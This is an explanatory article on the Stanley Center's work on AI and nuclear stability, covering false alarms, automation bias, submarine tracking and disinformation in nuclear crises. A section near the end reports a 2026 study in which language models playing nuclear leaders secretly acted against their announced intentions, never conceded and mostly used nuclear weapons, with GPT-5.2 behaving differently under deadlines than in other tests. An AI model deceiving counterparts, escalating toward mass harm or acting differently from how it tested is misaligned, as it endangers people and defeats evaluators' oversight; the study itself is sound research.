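# The Stanley Center for Peace and Security's work on AI and nuclear stability

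## What did the Stanley Center do on AI and nuclear weapons?

The Stanley Center for Peace and Security is a policy organisation in Muscatine, Iowa, that works on nuclear weapons, climate change and mass violence. Between 2017 and 2020 it organised several meetings about new information technologies and the risk of nuclear war, covering topics from cyberattacks and social media to artificial intelligence (AI). Its main publication on AI is *The Militarization of Artificial Intelligence* (the 2020 report), a collection of papers it published in June 2020 with the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA) and the Stimson Center, a think tank in Washington.

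Nuclear-armed states rely on sensors, computers and communication links to detect an attack and order a response. AI could make those systems faster or more accurate, or make them fail in new ways. It could also help one state find another's hidden missiles and submarines. Either change might affect what leaders do in a crisis.

### The organisation and its method

Max and Betty Stanley founded the organisation in 1956 as the Stanley Foundation. They based it in Muscatine, the home of Max Stanley's two international companies, according to the Stanley Center's *Local Commitment*. Max Stanley meant it to help the United Nations succeed, and the UN has remained a frequent partner. In the October 2019 announcement of its new name, the Center describes itself as an endowed private operating foundation, which means it funds its own programmes from its own capital.

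The organisation changed its name because of that status. Its president, Keith Porter, told local radio station WVIK that the word "foundation" misled people into thinking it only gave grants. The new name took effect on 11 November 2019, three months after the workshop that led to the 2020 report, so work credited to the "Stanley Foundation" in older documents appears under "Stanley Center" in newer ones.

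*Our Approach*, the Center's current account of its method, lists organising meetings, commissioning research, paying for fellowships and supporting journalism as the uses of its money. The Center also undertakes never to set an agenda alone and to help participants find common ground. Outsiders do most of the writing. Authors at other institutions wrote all five main texts in the 2020 report, and a Stanley Center programme officer, Benjamin Loehrke, co-signed the foreword. The Center gives little indication of its own position on AI beyond that foreword and its choice of whom to invite.

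### The vocabulary of nuclear stability

Most of the Center's work in this area concerns strategic stability. Vadim Kozyulin, the Russian contributor to the 2020 report, defines this as a state of relations in which, even in a crisis, neither side has a serious opportunity and incentive to launch a nuclear first strike. He takes the definition from a joint statement that the United States and the Soviet Union issued on 1 June 1990.

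This is Kozyulin's paraphrase. The original text, in the collection of the George H.W. Bush Presidential Library, contains no formal definition. In it, the two governments agreed that in future arms talks they would seek to remove incentives for a first strike, put fewer warheads on each missile or other delivery vehicle, and give priority to weapons that could survive an attack. A missile with ten warheads is a tempting target because an attacker may be able to destroy all ten with one or two of its own. The governments were also already worried about new technology, and promised measures against nuclear war by "accident, miscalculation, terrorism, or unexpected technological breakthrough".

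Four other terms follow from this one.

- **Crisis stability** is the part of strategic stability that concerns pressure to strike first during a confrontation. Kozyulin distinguishes it from arms race stability, which depends on whether states have reasons to keep enlarging their arsenals.
- **Second-strike capability** is the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a nuclear attack. When each side recognises that both have it, the result is mutually assured destruction, which may help to explain why nuclear powers avoided war with each other in the twentieth century.
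- **Counterforce** means attacks aimed at an opponent's nuclear weapons and the systems that control them. Such attacks are difficult largely because the attacker has to find mobile missiles or submarines and track them for long enough to hit them.
- **NC3**, or nuclear command, control and communications, covers the people, procedures and systems that warn of attack and carry launch orders. The Federation of American Scientists, in *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons Command, Control, and Communications Systems*, describes the American version as a "system of systems" with more than 200 components, and notes that some early-warning sensors already use simple forms of AI.

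Suppose two countries, A and B, have 100 missiles each, and B's leaders believe that a surprise attack by A would destroy at most ten of theirs, leaving at least 90 for retaliation. A has little reason to attack, and B can wait even if the two countries are close to war. Now suppose that A acquires better tracking technology, and B's leaders come to believe that a surprise attack would destroy 95 of their missiles. They could use all 100 if they fired now, but perhaps only five if A fired first.

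Suppose, using made-up numbers, that B's leaders rate a war that they start as a loss of 60 and a war in which A disarms them first as a loss of 100, with peace at zero. Waiting then carries an expected loss of 100 times the probability that A attacks. Once they put that probability above 60 per cent, striking first looks like the smaller loss. Before A improved its tracking, the two kinds of war would have been about equally bad for B, so B would have gained nothing by going first, however likely an attack seemed. A's leaders can follow this reasoning, so they now have cause to fear an attack from B and a reason to strike early themselves. B's leaders can see that too, so each government can have a reason to strike first even if neither wants a war.

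A's technology also does not need to work, since B's leaders act on what they believe about it. Jennifer Spindel, a political scientist at the University of New Hampshire, makes this point in her introduction to the 2020 report. She also writes that a country in B's position could respond without firing, by putting its forces on higher alert and authorising subordinates in advance to launch. That may deter A for a while, but it raises the risk of a launch by accident or because of a misreading.

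Spindel uses a looser notion of strategic stability than the one from 1990. She treats a situation as stable if war would start only because one side wants it, and never from accident or misperception. If both countries keep their missiles on submarines that nobody can find, the 1990 conditions hold even if one country has unreliable warning software that might falsely report an attack. By Spindel's standard, that situation is not stable.

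### The meetings, 2017 to 2019

The Center began working on AI after related work on cyber security and public information. In July 2017 it held a two-day event on cyber risks and nuclear command and control. That October it held a roundtable on how a nuclear crisis might unfold in the age of social media. The resulting brief, *Three Tweets to Midnight*, offers a framework for asking when in a crisis online information might disturb leaders' judgement, and ends with a list of open questions. A book with the same main title followed in 2020.

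The Stanley Foundation held its first workshop on autonomous machines in January 2018. The only trace of it is a footnote in *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, in which Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019) thank the foundation for convening a workshop to discuss an early draft. The finished paper, dated December 2019, covers automation in nuclear command and control, uncrewed nuclear-armed craft, and conventional autonomous weapons that could affect nuclear stability. They also acknowledge grants from the Carnegie Corporation of New York, the US Air Force Office of Scientific Research and the Minerva Research Initiative, a Pentagon programme for social science. They do not record who attended the workshop or what they changed as a result, so its influence on the paper is unknown. The workshop did bring the foundation into contact with Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a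 Washington think tank, who later wrote the American paper for the next workshop.

That workshop took place at UN headquarters in New York on 13 and 14 August 2019. UNODA, the Stimson Center and the Stanley Foundation convened it, and the Swiss government paid for it. It covered military AI in general, including nuclear weapons. The organisers were responding to UN Secretary-General António Guterres's 2018 disarmament agenda, which called for a better understanding of new military technologies and for human control over weapons.

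The participants came from UN member states, industry, universities and research institutes. In the foreword to the 2020 report, the organisers call this mixture a unique feature of the project and particularly emphasise the inclusion of technology firms. They wanted the firms to take part because private companies and universities develop most AI, largely for civilian purposes, and armed forces then adapt it. A meeting of diplomats alone would have left out many of the people who knew how the systems worked.

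### The 2020 report

Two publications came out of these meetings in the first half of 2020. Harold Trinkunas, Herb Lin and Loehrke edited *Three Tweets To Midnight* (2020), the book on social media and nuclear crises, which the Hoover Institution Press published. The Center held an online discussion of the book on 29 April. UNODA announced the second publication, the collection on AI, on 3 June. Its cover is dated August 2019, when the workshop took place.

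The foreword to the 2020 report credits two officials of the Swiss foreign ministry, Reto Wollenmann and Beatrice Müller, with guidance throughout the project, so Switzerland's part went beyond the money. After the foreword come five texts:

| Text | Author | When written |
|---|---|---|
| Summary of the workshop | Melanie Sisson, Stimson Center | After the workshop |
| Introduction on AI, nuclear weapons and strategic stability | Jennifer Spindel, University of New Hampshire | After the workshop |
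| "A US perspective" | Paul Scharre, Center for a New American Security | July 2019 |
| A Chinese perspective | China Arms Control and Disarmament Association | July 2019 |
| "A Russian perspective" | Vadim Kozyulin, PIR Center | July 2019, with later revisions |

The organisers commissioned the collection's three national papers for the workshop, and each is dated July 2019, a month before it. Scharre and the Chinese association cite nothing later than that month. But Kozyulin's endnotes include a news article from September 2019 and a translation dated October 2019, so the published version of his paper was finished after the workshop and may reflect what people said in New York. Sisson and Spindel both cite material from the autumn of 2019.

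The papers give perspectives from three countries, but none is a statement of a government's policy. Scharre and Kozyulin work for independent research centres, and Kozyulin is also a professor at Russia's Academy of Military Science. The Chinese association is a non-governmental organisation founded in Beijing in 2001. It signed its paper collectively, though Spindel names Wu Jinhuai as the author.

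Less of the collection is about nuclear weapons than its place in the Center's nuclear programme might suggest. Spindel's introduction is about them, and Kozyulin has a long section on threats to strategic stability. Scharre's paper is on military AI as a whole and addresses nuclear risks directly in one paragraph. The Chinese paper mentions nuclear weapons only in passing, as a comparison. Sisson's summary mentions them once, when she reports a debate about whether someone could use AI to corrupt command systems, including early-warning systems for nuclear attack.

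Sisson's three pages are the collection's only account of the meeting. She sorts the discussion into risks, benefits and governance, and indicates how widely participants agreed. "Some, though not all" doubted that existing international law could cover every military use of AI. She reports "general agreement" that several kinds of governance would be necessary. The only view she attributes to all participants is that discussion of military AI beyond autonomous weapons was still underdeveloped.

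A summary of this kind is decent evidence that informed people held certain views in August 2019, and it shows roughly which views met resistance, but it is poor evidence for much else. Sisson attributes no opinion to a person, a company or a government. Meetings often work this way so that officials can speak freely, and she does describe the discussion as candid. But readers cannot tell whether agreement on the need for limits on AI in nuclear systems included both American and Chinese officials, which would have been diplomatic news, or only academics. The organisers also chose the guests, so "general agreement" among them is weak evidence of opinion in defence ministries. Sisson reports that participants feared AI would encourage leaders to act too quickly, but nobody at the workshop tested a system or estimated a probability, so other evidence is needed to judge whether that fear is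 well founded.

Other organisers give the same warning about their own work. In July 2026 Pugwash, an international network of scientists concerned with nuclear weapons, gathered 20 specialists in Rome to discuss AI and nuclear risk. In *Rome workshop on AI and Nuclear Weapons* (2026), Pugwash asks readers not to treat the resulting report as a consensus statement.

Even a summary of published papers can overstate their agreement. Spindel writes that the authors agree there is promise in using AI to improve nuclear early warning, but the Chinese association's paper does not discuss the subject. Readers can catch this because the papers follow her introduction in the same volume, whereas nobody can check Sisson's account of the discussion in the same way.

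### Since 2020

From 26 to 28 September 2022, the Center and King's College London were partners in a conference at Wilton Park (2022), a British government agency that hosts policy discussions. The conference was on emerging technologies and the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and had support from the MacArthur Foundation. The organisers wanted to identify risks and opportunities for crisis stability and arms control, and to bring policy and technical specialists closer together. Their stated aims refer to "emerging technologies" and do not single out AI. According to the APLN, a network of Asia-Pacific specialists and former officials whose director spoke at one session, participants in that session discussed how the five nuclear powers that the treaty recognises could bring such technologies into their regular talks. In June 2023 the Center held an exploratory workshop on auditing risk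 reduction.

The Center's programme in 2026 concentrates on reducing the risk of nuclear use. Its *Nuclear Weapons* page presents research on the risk reduction centres that Washington and Moscow have used to exchange messages, and on the agreement between India and Pakistan not to attack each other's nuclear installations. The Center also trains researchers who work from open sources such as satellite images, runs an oral history project with BASIC, a British think tank, and supports early-career women and nonbinary people in nuclear, security or technology policy. On the same page, the Center writes that states are applying emerging technologies in ways that increase risks to peace, but it does not name AI. This is weak evidence that it has dropped the subject, because a programme page is only an outline and the Center holds some events by invitation only, including the online discussion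 of its own book in April 2020.

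## How could military AI make nuclear war more or less likely?

Most of the dangers described in the 2020 report arise well before anyone orders a launch. A satellite may falsely signal an attack, or a government may fear that its submarines are vulnerable and put its missiles on higher alert. AI could also make warnings more accurate and give leaders more time to think. Whether it does more good than harm depends heavily on where a state uses it and how much people trust it.

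### False alarms and automation bias

In September 1983, the Soviet satellite system Oko detected sunlight reflecting off clouds and reported that five American missiles were on their way. A siren sounded, and a red screen in front of the duty officer, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, flashed "launch" and "missile strike". Petrov later put the odds of a real attack at 50/50. He also thought five missiles was an oddly small number to start a nuclear war with, and he reported a malfunction.

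In *Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence*, the American paper in the 2020 report, Scharre (2019) warns that an officer facing another such alarm with a more complex and opaque system might not doubt the equipment as Petrov did. The reason is **automation bias**, the human tendency to trust a machine's output too much. In one experiment that Scharre cites, volunteers in a simulated fire followed a robot the wrong way through a smoke-filled building, even after hearing that it was broken. Horowitz and colleagues, whose draft paper was discussed at the Center's January 2018 workshop, add evidence from flight simulators. People using good but imperfect automation missed problems that it had not flagged, and followed it when their training suggested that the aircraft was at risk.

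During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down a British aircraft and an American one, killing three people. Spindel describes the Patriot as operating in an automated mode that lets it fire without human involvement, in which case a rule requiring human approval might have saved the aircraft. Scharre writes that humans were in the loop and failed to stop it, which would mean the Army already had such a rule. Scharre's account has better support, since Horowitz and colleagues draw on Army investigations which found that operators held the final decision to fire and worked in a culture of "trusting the system without question".

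People can also trust algorithms too little. Horowitz and colleagues cite experiments in which people lost confidence in algorithms faster than in humans after seeing them make mistakes. Operators could therefore come to ignore a warning system entirely if it has a long record of false alarms.

Another difficulty is that machine learning needs examples, and there are none of a surprise nuclear attack. In the 1980s the Soviet Union ran Operation RYaN, an intelligence programme that used a computer program to weigh signs of an American first strike, such as the stocks in blood banks and the locations of senior officials. According to Horowitz and colleagues, intelligence officers tended to submit information that matched what Moscow already believed, and the program's assessments then reinforced that belief. Many Soviet leaders had trained as engineers, which may have made them more willing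 to accept a numerical answer. In 1983 Moscow reportedly raised the readiness of some forces during Able Archer, a NATO exercise, because it feared the exercise was the start of an attack.

Newer methods can detect unusual activity without a prior description of what an attack looks like. But a state preparing to strike first may look much like one that expects to be struck and is preparing to retaliate. An anomaly detector can therefore show analysts where to look, but little about what the other side intends.

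### What an alarm is worth

Most alarms from even a very accurate warning system can be false. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of a nuclear attack in a given period is 1 in a million. The system detects 99.9 per cent of attacks, and in a period without one it has a 1 in 100,000 chance of raising a false alarm. Over a billion periods there would be about 1,000 attacks, and the system would detect 999 of them. It would also raise about 10,000 false alarms, so only about 9 per cent of its alarms would be real.

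Checking helps only if the check brings in something new. The table varies the example, again with invented numbers.

| What happens after the first alarm | Chance that an alarm which passes is real |
|---|---|
| No check | 9% |
| An officer approves every real alarm and 90% of false ones | 10% |
| An officer approves every real alarm and 10% of false ones | 50% |
| A second, equally good sensor with unrelated errors must agree | 99.99% |
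| A second sensor must agree, but shares a tenth of the first one's false alarms | 50% |

The officer in the second row suffers from automation bias and adds almost nothing. Petrov was useful because he added information the satellites lacked about how a real attack would probably begin. The last two rows show why a second sensor should work on a different physical principle from the first. For example, ground radar works differently from a satellite that detects the flash of a launch. Two AI systems trained on the same data could make the same mistakes, like the sensors in the last row.

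Requiring two sensors to agree also roughly doubles the chance of missing a real attack, from 0.1 to 0.2 per cent. Horowitz and colleagues report that American officials worry most about false alarms, while Chinese officials worry more about a system that fails to warn of a disarming strike.

The share of alarms that are real also depends on how likely an attack was to begin with. If the chance were 1 in 1,000, as it might be in a severe crisis, 99 per cent of alarms would be real even without a check. A programme like RYaN could do damage by misleading leaders into believing that the chance was that high. They would then treat an alarm as almost certainly real when it was still 91 per cent likely to be false.

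Real governments do not know these numbers. They can count false alarms in peacetime and check their sensors against missile tests, but they have no data from an actual nuclear attack. Horowitz and colleagues warn that years of good peacetime performance could make leaders more confident in the system than its record justifies.

### Better warning and more time

The same arithmetic supports the case for AI. If better software cut the false-alarm rate in the example from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in a million, half of all alarms would be real instead of 9 per cent. Scharre accepts that accurate warning of a surprise attack could be stabilising, because a state that knew it could not achieve surprise might not attempt one.

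Spindel argues that AI could give leaders more time to decide how to respond to a missile warning by interpreting sensor data faster than analysts can. A nuclear-armed missile can reach its target in as little as eight minutes, and the analysts' work takes up part of that time. She also suggests that an AI system might have flagged the 1983 false alarm of five missiles as anomalous, as Petrov did, and referred it to a person. Outside a crisis, similar tools could monitor reactors, inventories and movements of nuclear material for unexplained changes.

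Horowitz and colleagues add that AI could make communications more resilient. Long-endurance drones could relay orders if an enemy destroyed satellites, and networks could repair themselves after jamming. Leaders who trust that their orders will still get through in an hour have less reason to issue them now. Display design could also help. If Petrov's screen had shown a "flash", which is what the satellite had measured, he would have had to interpret it himself. This would have taken a little time, but he would have been less likely to take the machine's conclusion as fact.

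AI might reduce some states' reliance on nuclear weapons. Commercial technology spreads quickly, so a weaker country might be able to defend itself with cheap autonomous weapons and have less need for nuclear threats. If AI instead widened the gap in conventional strength, the weaker side would have more reason to use nuclear weapons to avoid defeat.

Horowitz and colleagues call many of the improvements to command systems speculative, and the debate was still unresolved several years later. *Out of the Loop Again* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) describes optimists, who think automation strengthens deterrence and early warning, and pessimists, who think the systems will fail and that nobody has the data to train them properly. Some optimists go much further than anyone in the 2020 report. The 2025 paper quotes Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, who argued in 2019 that the United States might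 need an automated strategic response system based on AI.

### Deciding in advance and deciding too fast

**Predelegation** means authorising a subordinate or machine in advance to take an action that a leader would otherwise decide on at the time. Scharre's objection to it applies even to a machine that works perfectly. During the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, American leaders decided to attack if Soviet forces shot down a US reconnaissance plane over Cuba. When Soviet forces did shoot one down, the leaders changed their minds, but a machine given the original instruction would have attacked.

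Yet predelegation can also reduce the pressure on leaders to launch quickly, which seems to have been the purpose of Perimeter, a Soviet "dead hand" system. Former Soviet officers told interviewers that officials would have switched it on in a crisis. If its sensors then detected a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory and the General Staff sent no order to halt, it would have waited between 15 minutes and an hour and then passed launch authority to officers in a bunker. Soviet leaders who trusted the system had less reason to fire on an ambiguous warning, because retaliation would follow even if they were dead. But it also created a route to nuclear war that bypassed most of the chain of command. Accounts differ on how automatic Perimeter was, and some former officials say that it never entered service.

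Moscow kept the system secret, but a state could advertise one to frighten its opponents. In 2019 Horowitz and colleagues thought it would be hard to make such a threat convincing, because a government cannot easily show others what its software will do. Later survey experiments by Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that automated nuclear threats may be more credible than ordinary ones because they reduce human control. That would give governments a reason to build systems that are dangerous in an accident.

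Scharre draws his warnings about speed from financial markets. In May 2010 trading algorithms contributed to a "flash crash" in which the US stock market lost nearly 10 per cent of its value in minutes. Two years later a runaway algorithm at Knight Capital, a trading firm, lost $460 million in 45 minutes, more than the firm's total assets. Regulators now use circuit breakers to suspend trading when prices move too quickly. War has no regulator, so each side would have to build limits into its own systems, with no guarantee that the other had done the same.

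The comparison is loose because trading algorithms react to one another in microseconds, whereas even Perimeter, as most accounts describe it, left the launch decision to people. It fits cyberattacks and fast conventional fighting better. Horowitz and colleagues explain that such fighting could still turn nuclear because a government that cannot follow the battle, and fears losing its command system before it understands what is happening, may escalate while it can.

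Competition could also push militaries to field systems too early, which Scharre calls a "race to the bottom on safety". He contrasts armed forces with Waymo, a self-driving car company that by 2019 had driven more than 10 million miles on public roads and was simulating another 10 million every day. No military can practise real war on that scale. But he also points out that commanders have little use for a weapon they cannot control, which gives them reasons to test it.

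### Hunting submarines and striking command systems

Submarines are difficult to find, which makes them the safest place to keep weapons for retaliation. Kozyulin expects large fleets of uncrewed vessels to track them across the oceans, and gives the US Navy's Sea Hunter as a prototype. If this worked, he writes, nuclear submarines might no longer be invulnerable. According to Spindel, Kozyulin also suggests that AI could enable precision strikes on command, control and communication systems. Kozyulin thinks AI could help missile defence too, by linking the satellites that track missiles with the systems that intercept them. A country facing all of this might lose most of its weapons in a first strike and have the rest shot down when it retaliated.

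Horowitz and colleagues largely reject the submarine claim. An attacker has to detect an object, identify it as a missile submarine, keep track of it and bring a weapon within range, which can take hours or days. Small, cheap drones carry short-range sensors, and most run on batteries. Radio works badly under water, so a drone that finds a submarine may have trouble reporting it. Covering even a small part of the ocean would take huge numbers of drones, and the defender could jam, deceive or sink them. Narrow straits are easier to watch, but only Chinese and British submarines must pass through them to threaten their main targets, and China can reach the same targets with mobile missiles on land.

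The attacker would also have to destroy the whole fleet at nearly the same moment. Suppose a country has ten submarines at sea and an attacker has a 95 per cent chance of sinking each one, independently of the others. The chance of sinking all ten is only about 60 per cent. Few leaders would accept the remaining chance, about 40 per cent, that at least one submarine survives, because a single submarine could destroy several cities.

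As Spindel argues, a government that believes, rightly or wrongly, that a rival has a counterforce ability may raise its alert level, predelegate launch authority or even strike first. Horowitz and colleagues also expect higher alerts and predelegation, although they think the fear is mostly misplaced on technical grounds. Reassurance is difficult because software is hard to inspect from outside. A government can count a rival's submarines from satellite photographs of a port, but it cannot see whether the rival's software for analysing sonar data has become good enough to find submarines.

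### Which states would be tempted to automate?

Horowitz and colleagues expect the temptation to automate to be greatest among states that doubt their second-strike capability. A country confident that it could retaliate after an attack gains little from reacting a few minutes sooner and has good reason to avoid the risk of a malfunction, but a country that expects to lose its missiles or leaders in the first minutes may accept that risk. So when one country gets better at finding another's weapons, it may give the other a reason to automate.

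Uncrewed nuclear delivery vehicles are the clearest case of how military AI could affect the risk of nuclear war. American B-2 bomber crews have flown missions of up to 40 hours, while uncrewed aircraft have stayed up for 80 hours. A nuclear-armed drone kept in the air would be hard to destroy in a surprise attack. It might also appeal to a ruler who fears a coup and wants only a few trusted people to control the weapons. US Air Force generals have said they want crews on nuclear bombers. A Russian general said in 2012 that his country could have an uncrewed nuclear bomber in the 2040s.

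A drone on patrol has nobody aboard to take over if its communications link fails. In 2011 an American RQ-170 surveillance drone came down in Iran, which gained access to its technology. The consequences would have been far worse if the drone had been carrying a nuclear weapon. Hackers could also seize such a drone, or a third country might use it to start a war between two others.

In 2018, President Vladimir Putin presented Poseidon, a nuclear-armed and nuclear-powered Russian torpedo, as an answer to American missile defences. At its reported top speed of 70 knots, it would need about 57 hours to reach New York from the Barents Sea. If Russia could not recall it, it might still be on its way after Russia and the United States had agreed to stop fighting. Horowitz and colleagues found no evidence that Poseidon could choose its own target.

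### What general-purpose models change

Scharre described systems that could do only what someone had programmed or trained them to do. That description is now out of date, because a single general-purpose language model can write software, summarise intelligence and produce arguments about deterrence. This makes AI much easier to use for advising leaders in a crisis.

Other weaknesses on his list persist. In June 2025, SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, published *Impact of Military Artificial Intelligence on Nuclear Escalation Risk* by Vladislav Chernavskikh and Jules Palayer. They count brittleness, opacity and vulnerability to manipulated data among the limits of military AI, and add newer concerns, including "hallucinations", in which a model produces false information, and the loss of skill among operators who rely on AI.

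In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London tested how language models handle a nuclear crisis. He had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers in 21 games. On each turn, both models assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, announced an intention and then secretly chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. The 30 options ran from surrender to all-out nuclear war. A nuclear-level action had a 5 to 15 per cent chance of accidentally becoming a more extreme one, and the opponent could not tell that this was unintended.

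At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games. Models never chose any of the eight options that involved a concession or surrender. After a nuclear-level move, the opponent de-escalated only 25 per cent of the time. All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once, and in the other two cases GPT-5.2 selected a less extreme action that the accident rule escalated to all-out war.

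These figures are weak evidence of how often a real crisis would turn nuclear. The rules penalized restraint by awarding territory to whichever side escalated further, and a large enough lead won the game. The instructions described one leader as highly tolerant of risk, and some scenarios included a warning that an opportunity might not come again. Payne had no human players in the same game for comparison, although he cites an earlier study in which language models were more aggressive than national security experts in a US-China scenario. He acknowledges that 21 games are too few for firm statistics, and developers have since released stronger models.

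The more useful result is that GPT-5.2 behaved very differently in games with a deadline. It lost all four of its games against other models when there was no deadline, and rarely went beyond nuclear signalling. With a deadline, it won six out of eight games and used tactical nuclear weapons in all eight. The deadlines came with different scenarios, so Payne cannot be sure that time pressure alone caused the change. But anyone who had tested GPT-5.2 only in the games without a deadline would have judged it cautious. Scharre feared in 2019 that a system might pass its tests in training and then fail in war because conditions were slightly different. GPT-5.2, though more capable and flexible, has a version of the same problem.

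Payne notes that nobody proposes letting language models make nuclear decisions. The models could still influence those decisions. SIPRI warns that opaque recommendations from an AI adviser can bias a leader towards acting, and that AI outside the nuclear forces can shorten the time for a decision. Conventional and nuclear forces also share equipment. American early-warning satellites detect both kinds of attack, and Russia's Iskander system can launch missiles with either kind of warhead. A state might use AI to mount a cyberattack on such a satellite for purely conventional reasons, and its opponent might conclude that an attack on its nuclear deterrent had begun. Human control over nuclear launches would not prevent that mistake, because a human leader would be making it.

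## How could manipulated information affect leaders in a nuclear crisis?

Leaders can misjudge a crisis even if every sensor works, because an opponent can spread false information through television and phones, both to them and to the voters whose opinions they worry about. The Stanley Center's work on this problem is mainly about social media, where AI is used in bots (automated accounts that imitate people) and in the algorithms that choose what each user sees. The Center's 2020 work treated convincing fake video as a future danger.

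The work began with a discussion at Stanford University in spring 2017, when President Donald Trump was threatening North Korea online. Loehrke recalled in an interview with Movroydis that he, Herbert Lin and Harold Trinkunas had wondered whether a tweet could start a nuclear war. After the October roundtable, they thought this question was too narrow. According to the Stanley Center's account of the meeting, false information would probably do most of its damage early in a crisis, or before it. In some scenarios, a leader would have four minutes or less to decide whether to use nuclear weapons. Stress also makes people less receptive to information that contradicts their beliefs, so the leader would act largely on impressions formed over the preceding days, weeks or years.

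*Three Tweets to Midnight*, the 2020 book that followed the roundtable, proposes that falsehoods, or simply too many messages, spread online and either stir up a public that demands action or reach the leader directly. In this account, the leader is short of time, relies on intuition and becomes more likely to misread the opponent or escalate. The roundtable's organisers had written that it was unclear under which conditions, "if any", such influence on leaders was possible.

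### The Cuban Missile Crisis with smartphones

President John F. Kennedy learned on 16 October 1962 that Soviet missiles were in Cuba, and he told the public on 22 October. In *Crisis Stability and the Impact of the Information Ecosystem*, Ven Bruusgaard and Kerr (2020) stress how much those six days mattered. The White House persuaded the *New York Times* and the *Washington Post* to delay their stories. Kennedy and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, both reacted aggressively at first but later preferred caution.

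In *Retweets to Midnight*, the book's opening chapter, Jablanski, Lin and Trinkunas (2020) imagine the Cuban missile crisis happening today. Amateur analysts find the missiles in commercial satellite images and on 12 October publish the images, which go viral while foreign accounts cast doubt on them. Pentagon officials who want an invasion leak the plan to force Kennedy to approve it. He may no longer be free to choose which of Khrushchev's letters to answer, a choice that helped to end the real crisis. An invasion in 1962 could have been disastrous because, as former defence secretary William Perry has pointed out, Soviet forces in Cuba already had tactical nuclear weapons and permission to use them against invaders, though Kennedy did not know this.

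The chapter places the imagined leak four days before the president's announcement, but it would have come ten days before his speech and four days before Kennedy himself knew about the missiles. He would therefore have had no time to deliberate in private.

Modern technology might also have prevented the Cuban missile crisis. Ven Bruusgaard and Kerr think a repeat is less likely today because satellites would reveal a similar missile deployment sooner. Leaders can also exchange messages almost instantly, whereas in 1962 private letters took hours or days to arrive and be translated. The thought experiment is useful for identifying what helped Kennedy, above all secrecy and time, but it cannot show that he would have ordered an invasion without them.

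### Fast judgement and large numbers

The psychological part of the argument comes from Slovic and Lin's *The Caveman and the Bomb in the Digital Age* (2020). It uses a common distinction between fast thinking, which relies on intuition and gut feeling, and slow thinking, which relies on deliberation and often calculation. Fast thinking works well for most daily decisions but badly for nuclear war, partly because feelings do not grow in proportion to the numbers involved.

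Slovic and Lin use the term "psychic numbing" for people's tendency to care greatly about the first life and less about each additional one. If every life has equal value, saving twice as many lives should be worth twice as much. If, for illustration, concern instead grew with the square root of the number of deaths, a war that killed 100 million people would feel only ten times as bad as one that killed a million. In some studies of charitable giving, concern even fell as the number of victims rose.

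A related problem is the prominence effect, in which people who find two values hard to compare often choose the one that is easier to defend. For a national leader, that will usually be security, and the leader may hardly consider foreign civilians.

For evidence specific to nuclear weapons, Slovic and Lin cite a 2017 survey in which the political scientists Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino asked Americans about a hypothetical war with Iran. Almost 60 per cent put protecting US troops and achieving American war aims first, even when this meant deliberately killing millions of foreign civilians. This suggests that public opinion would not reliably restrain a president. But the respondents were ordinary citizens, and the survey did not test whether social media or a deadline would have changed their answers.

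Slow thinking does not guarantee restraint either. The expected death toll of the American nuclear war plan rose from about 15 million in 1955 to more than 200 million in 1961, even though planners had those six years to think about it. Slovic and Lin take these figures from Daniel Ellsberg, a former military analyst, who wrote that planners had simply assumed hydrogen bombs would replace atomic bombs against much the same targets.

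Slovic and Lin infer the connection to social media. They reason that posts are short, frequent and full of images, so people probably process them quickly, and that leaders who use social media are just as susceptible. The book's editors, Trinkunas, Lin and Loehrke (2020), are more cautious. In *What Can Be Done to Minimize the Effects of the Global Information Ecosystem*, they list the effect of social media on intuitive reasoning as an open question, with only a few academic studies on it. They also mention research suggesting that people think more slowly when the stakes are high and personal, which would counteract the proposed effect.

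### Bots and public pressure

Bots can make a small campaign look like a mass movement. *Gaming Communication on the Global Stage* (Kumleben and Woolley, 2020) describes several kinds. Some repost a message until it seems popular, and others bury a topic under irrelevant posts, as the Syrian government's bots did to news about the civil war. "Sleeper" bots stay quiet for long periods to build a believable history. One estimate in 2018 put bots at up to 15 per cent of Twitter's 335 million users, or about 50 million accounts.

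It is doubtful that any of this changes people's minds. O'Loughlin (2020), in *The Impact of the Information Ecosystem on Public Opinion during Nuclear Crises*, cites an analysis of 49 field experiments in which political campaigning had, on average, no effect on which candidate voters chose. He thinks people interpret a crisis through long-held stories about their own country and its rivals, and that social media mostly make existing opinions visible. The experiments were about elections, so they are only indirect evidence about a nuclear crisis. An average effect of zero could also hide groups moving in opposite directions. Still, the experiments are evidence against the idea that a foreign government could easily create public demand for war.

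Bots can influence a leader without persuading any voters, by misleading the leader about what voters want. Kumleben and Woolley are particularly worried about this because a populist leader may treat social media as the voice of the people. Real public anger can also put pressure on a leader. Jablanski and colleagues cite research, based on evidence from China, that people strongly disapprove when their government does nothing about a provocation. Leaders can also create this pressure themselves if they spread a rumour to rally support and then find it humiliating to back down.

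### Has false information moved leaders?

The clearest case in the book dates from December 2016, when a fake news site reported that Israel had threatened Pakistan with nuclear weapons. Pakistan's defence minister, Khawaja Asif, responded on Twitter with a veiled nuclear threat, a reminder that Pakistan was a nuclear state too. Israel's defence ministry denied the story, also on Twitter, and the matter ended there. Nothing in the book suggests that the false story affected Pakistan's forces.

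The Qatar crisis of 2017 had larger consequences but is weaker evidence. Hackers reportedly planted inflammatory remarks attributed to Qatar's ruler on the state news agency, and neighbouring countries cut diplomatic ties and closed air and land routes. The roundtable's organisers described the crisis as sparked by disinformation. Trinkunas later told Movroydis that Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates had used a fake story to justify their own hostile steps. If he is right, the story had not deceived the leaders who used it.

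False information can be aimed at a single politician. During Britain's 2017 election, Labour Party staff disagreed with their leader, Jeremy Corbyn, about advertising. According to a former party official, they spent about £5,000 on online advertisements targeted at Corbyn and his close aides so that he would believe the campaign was using his preferred messages. The trick depended on insiders who knew him well, and he had little reason to be suspicious about his own campaign. A foreign government would find it harder to mislead a leader about an enemy's missiles, because intelligence agencies would also be reporting on them.

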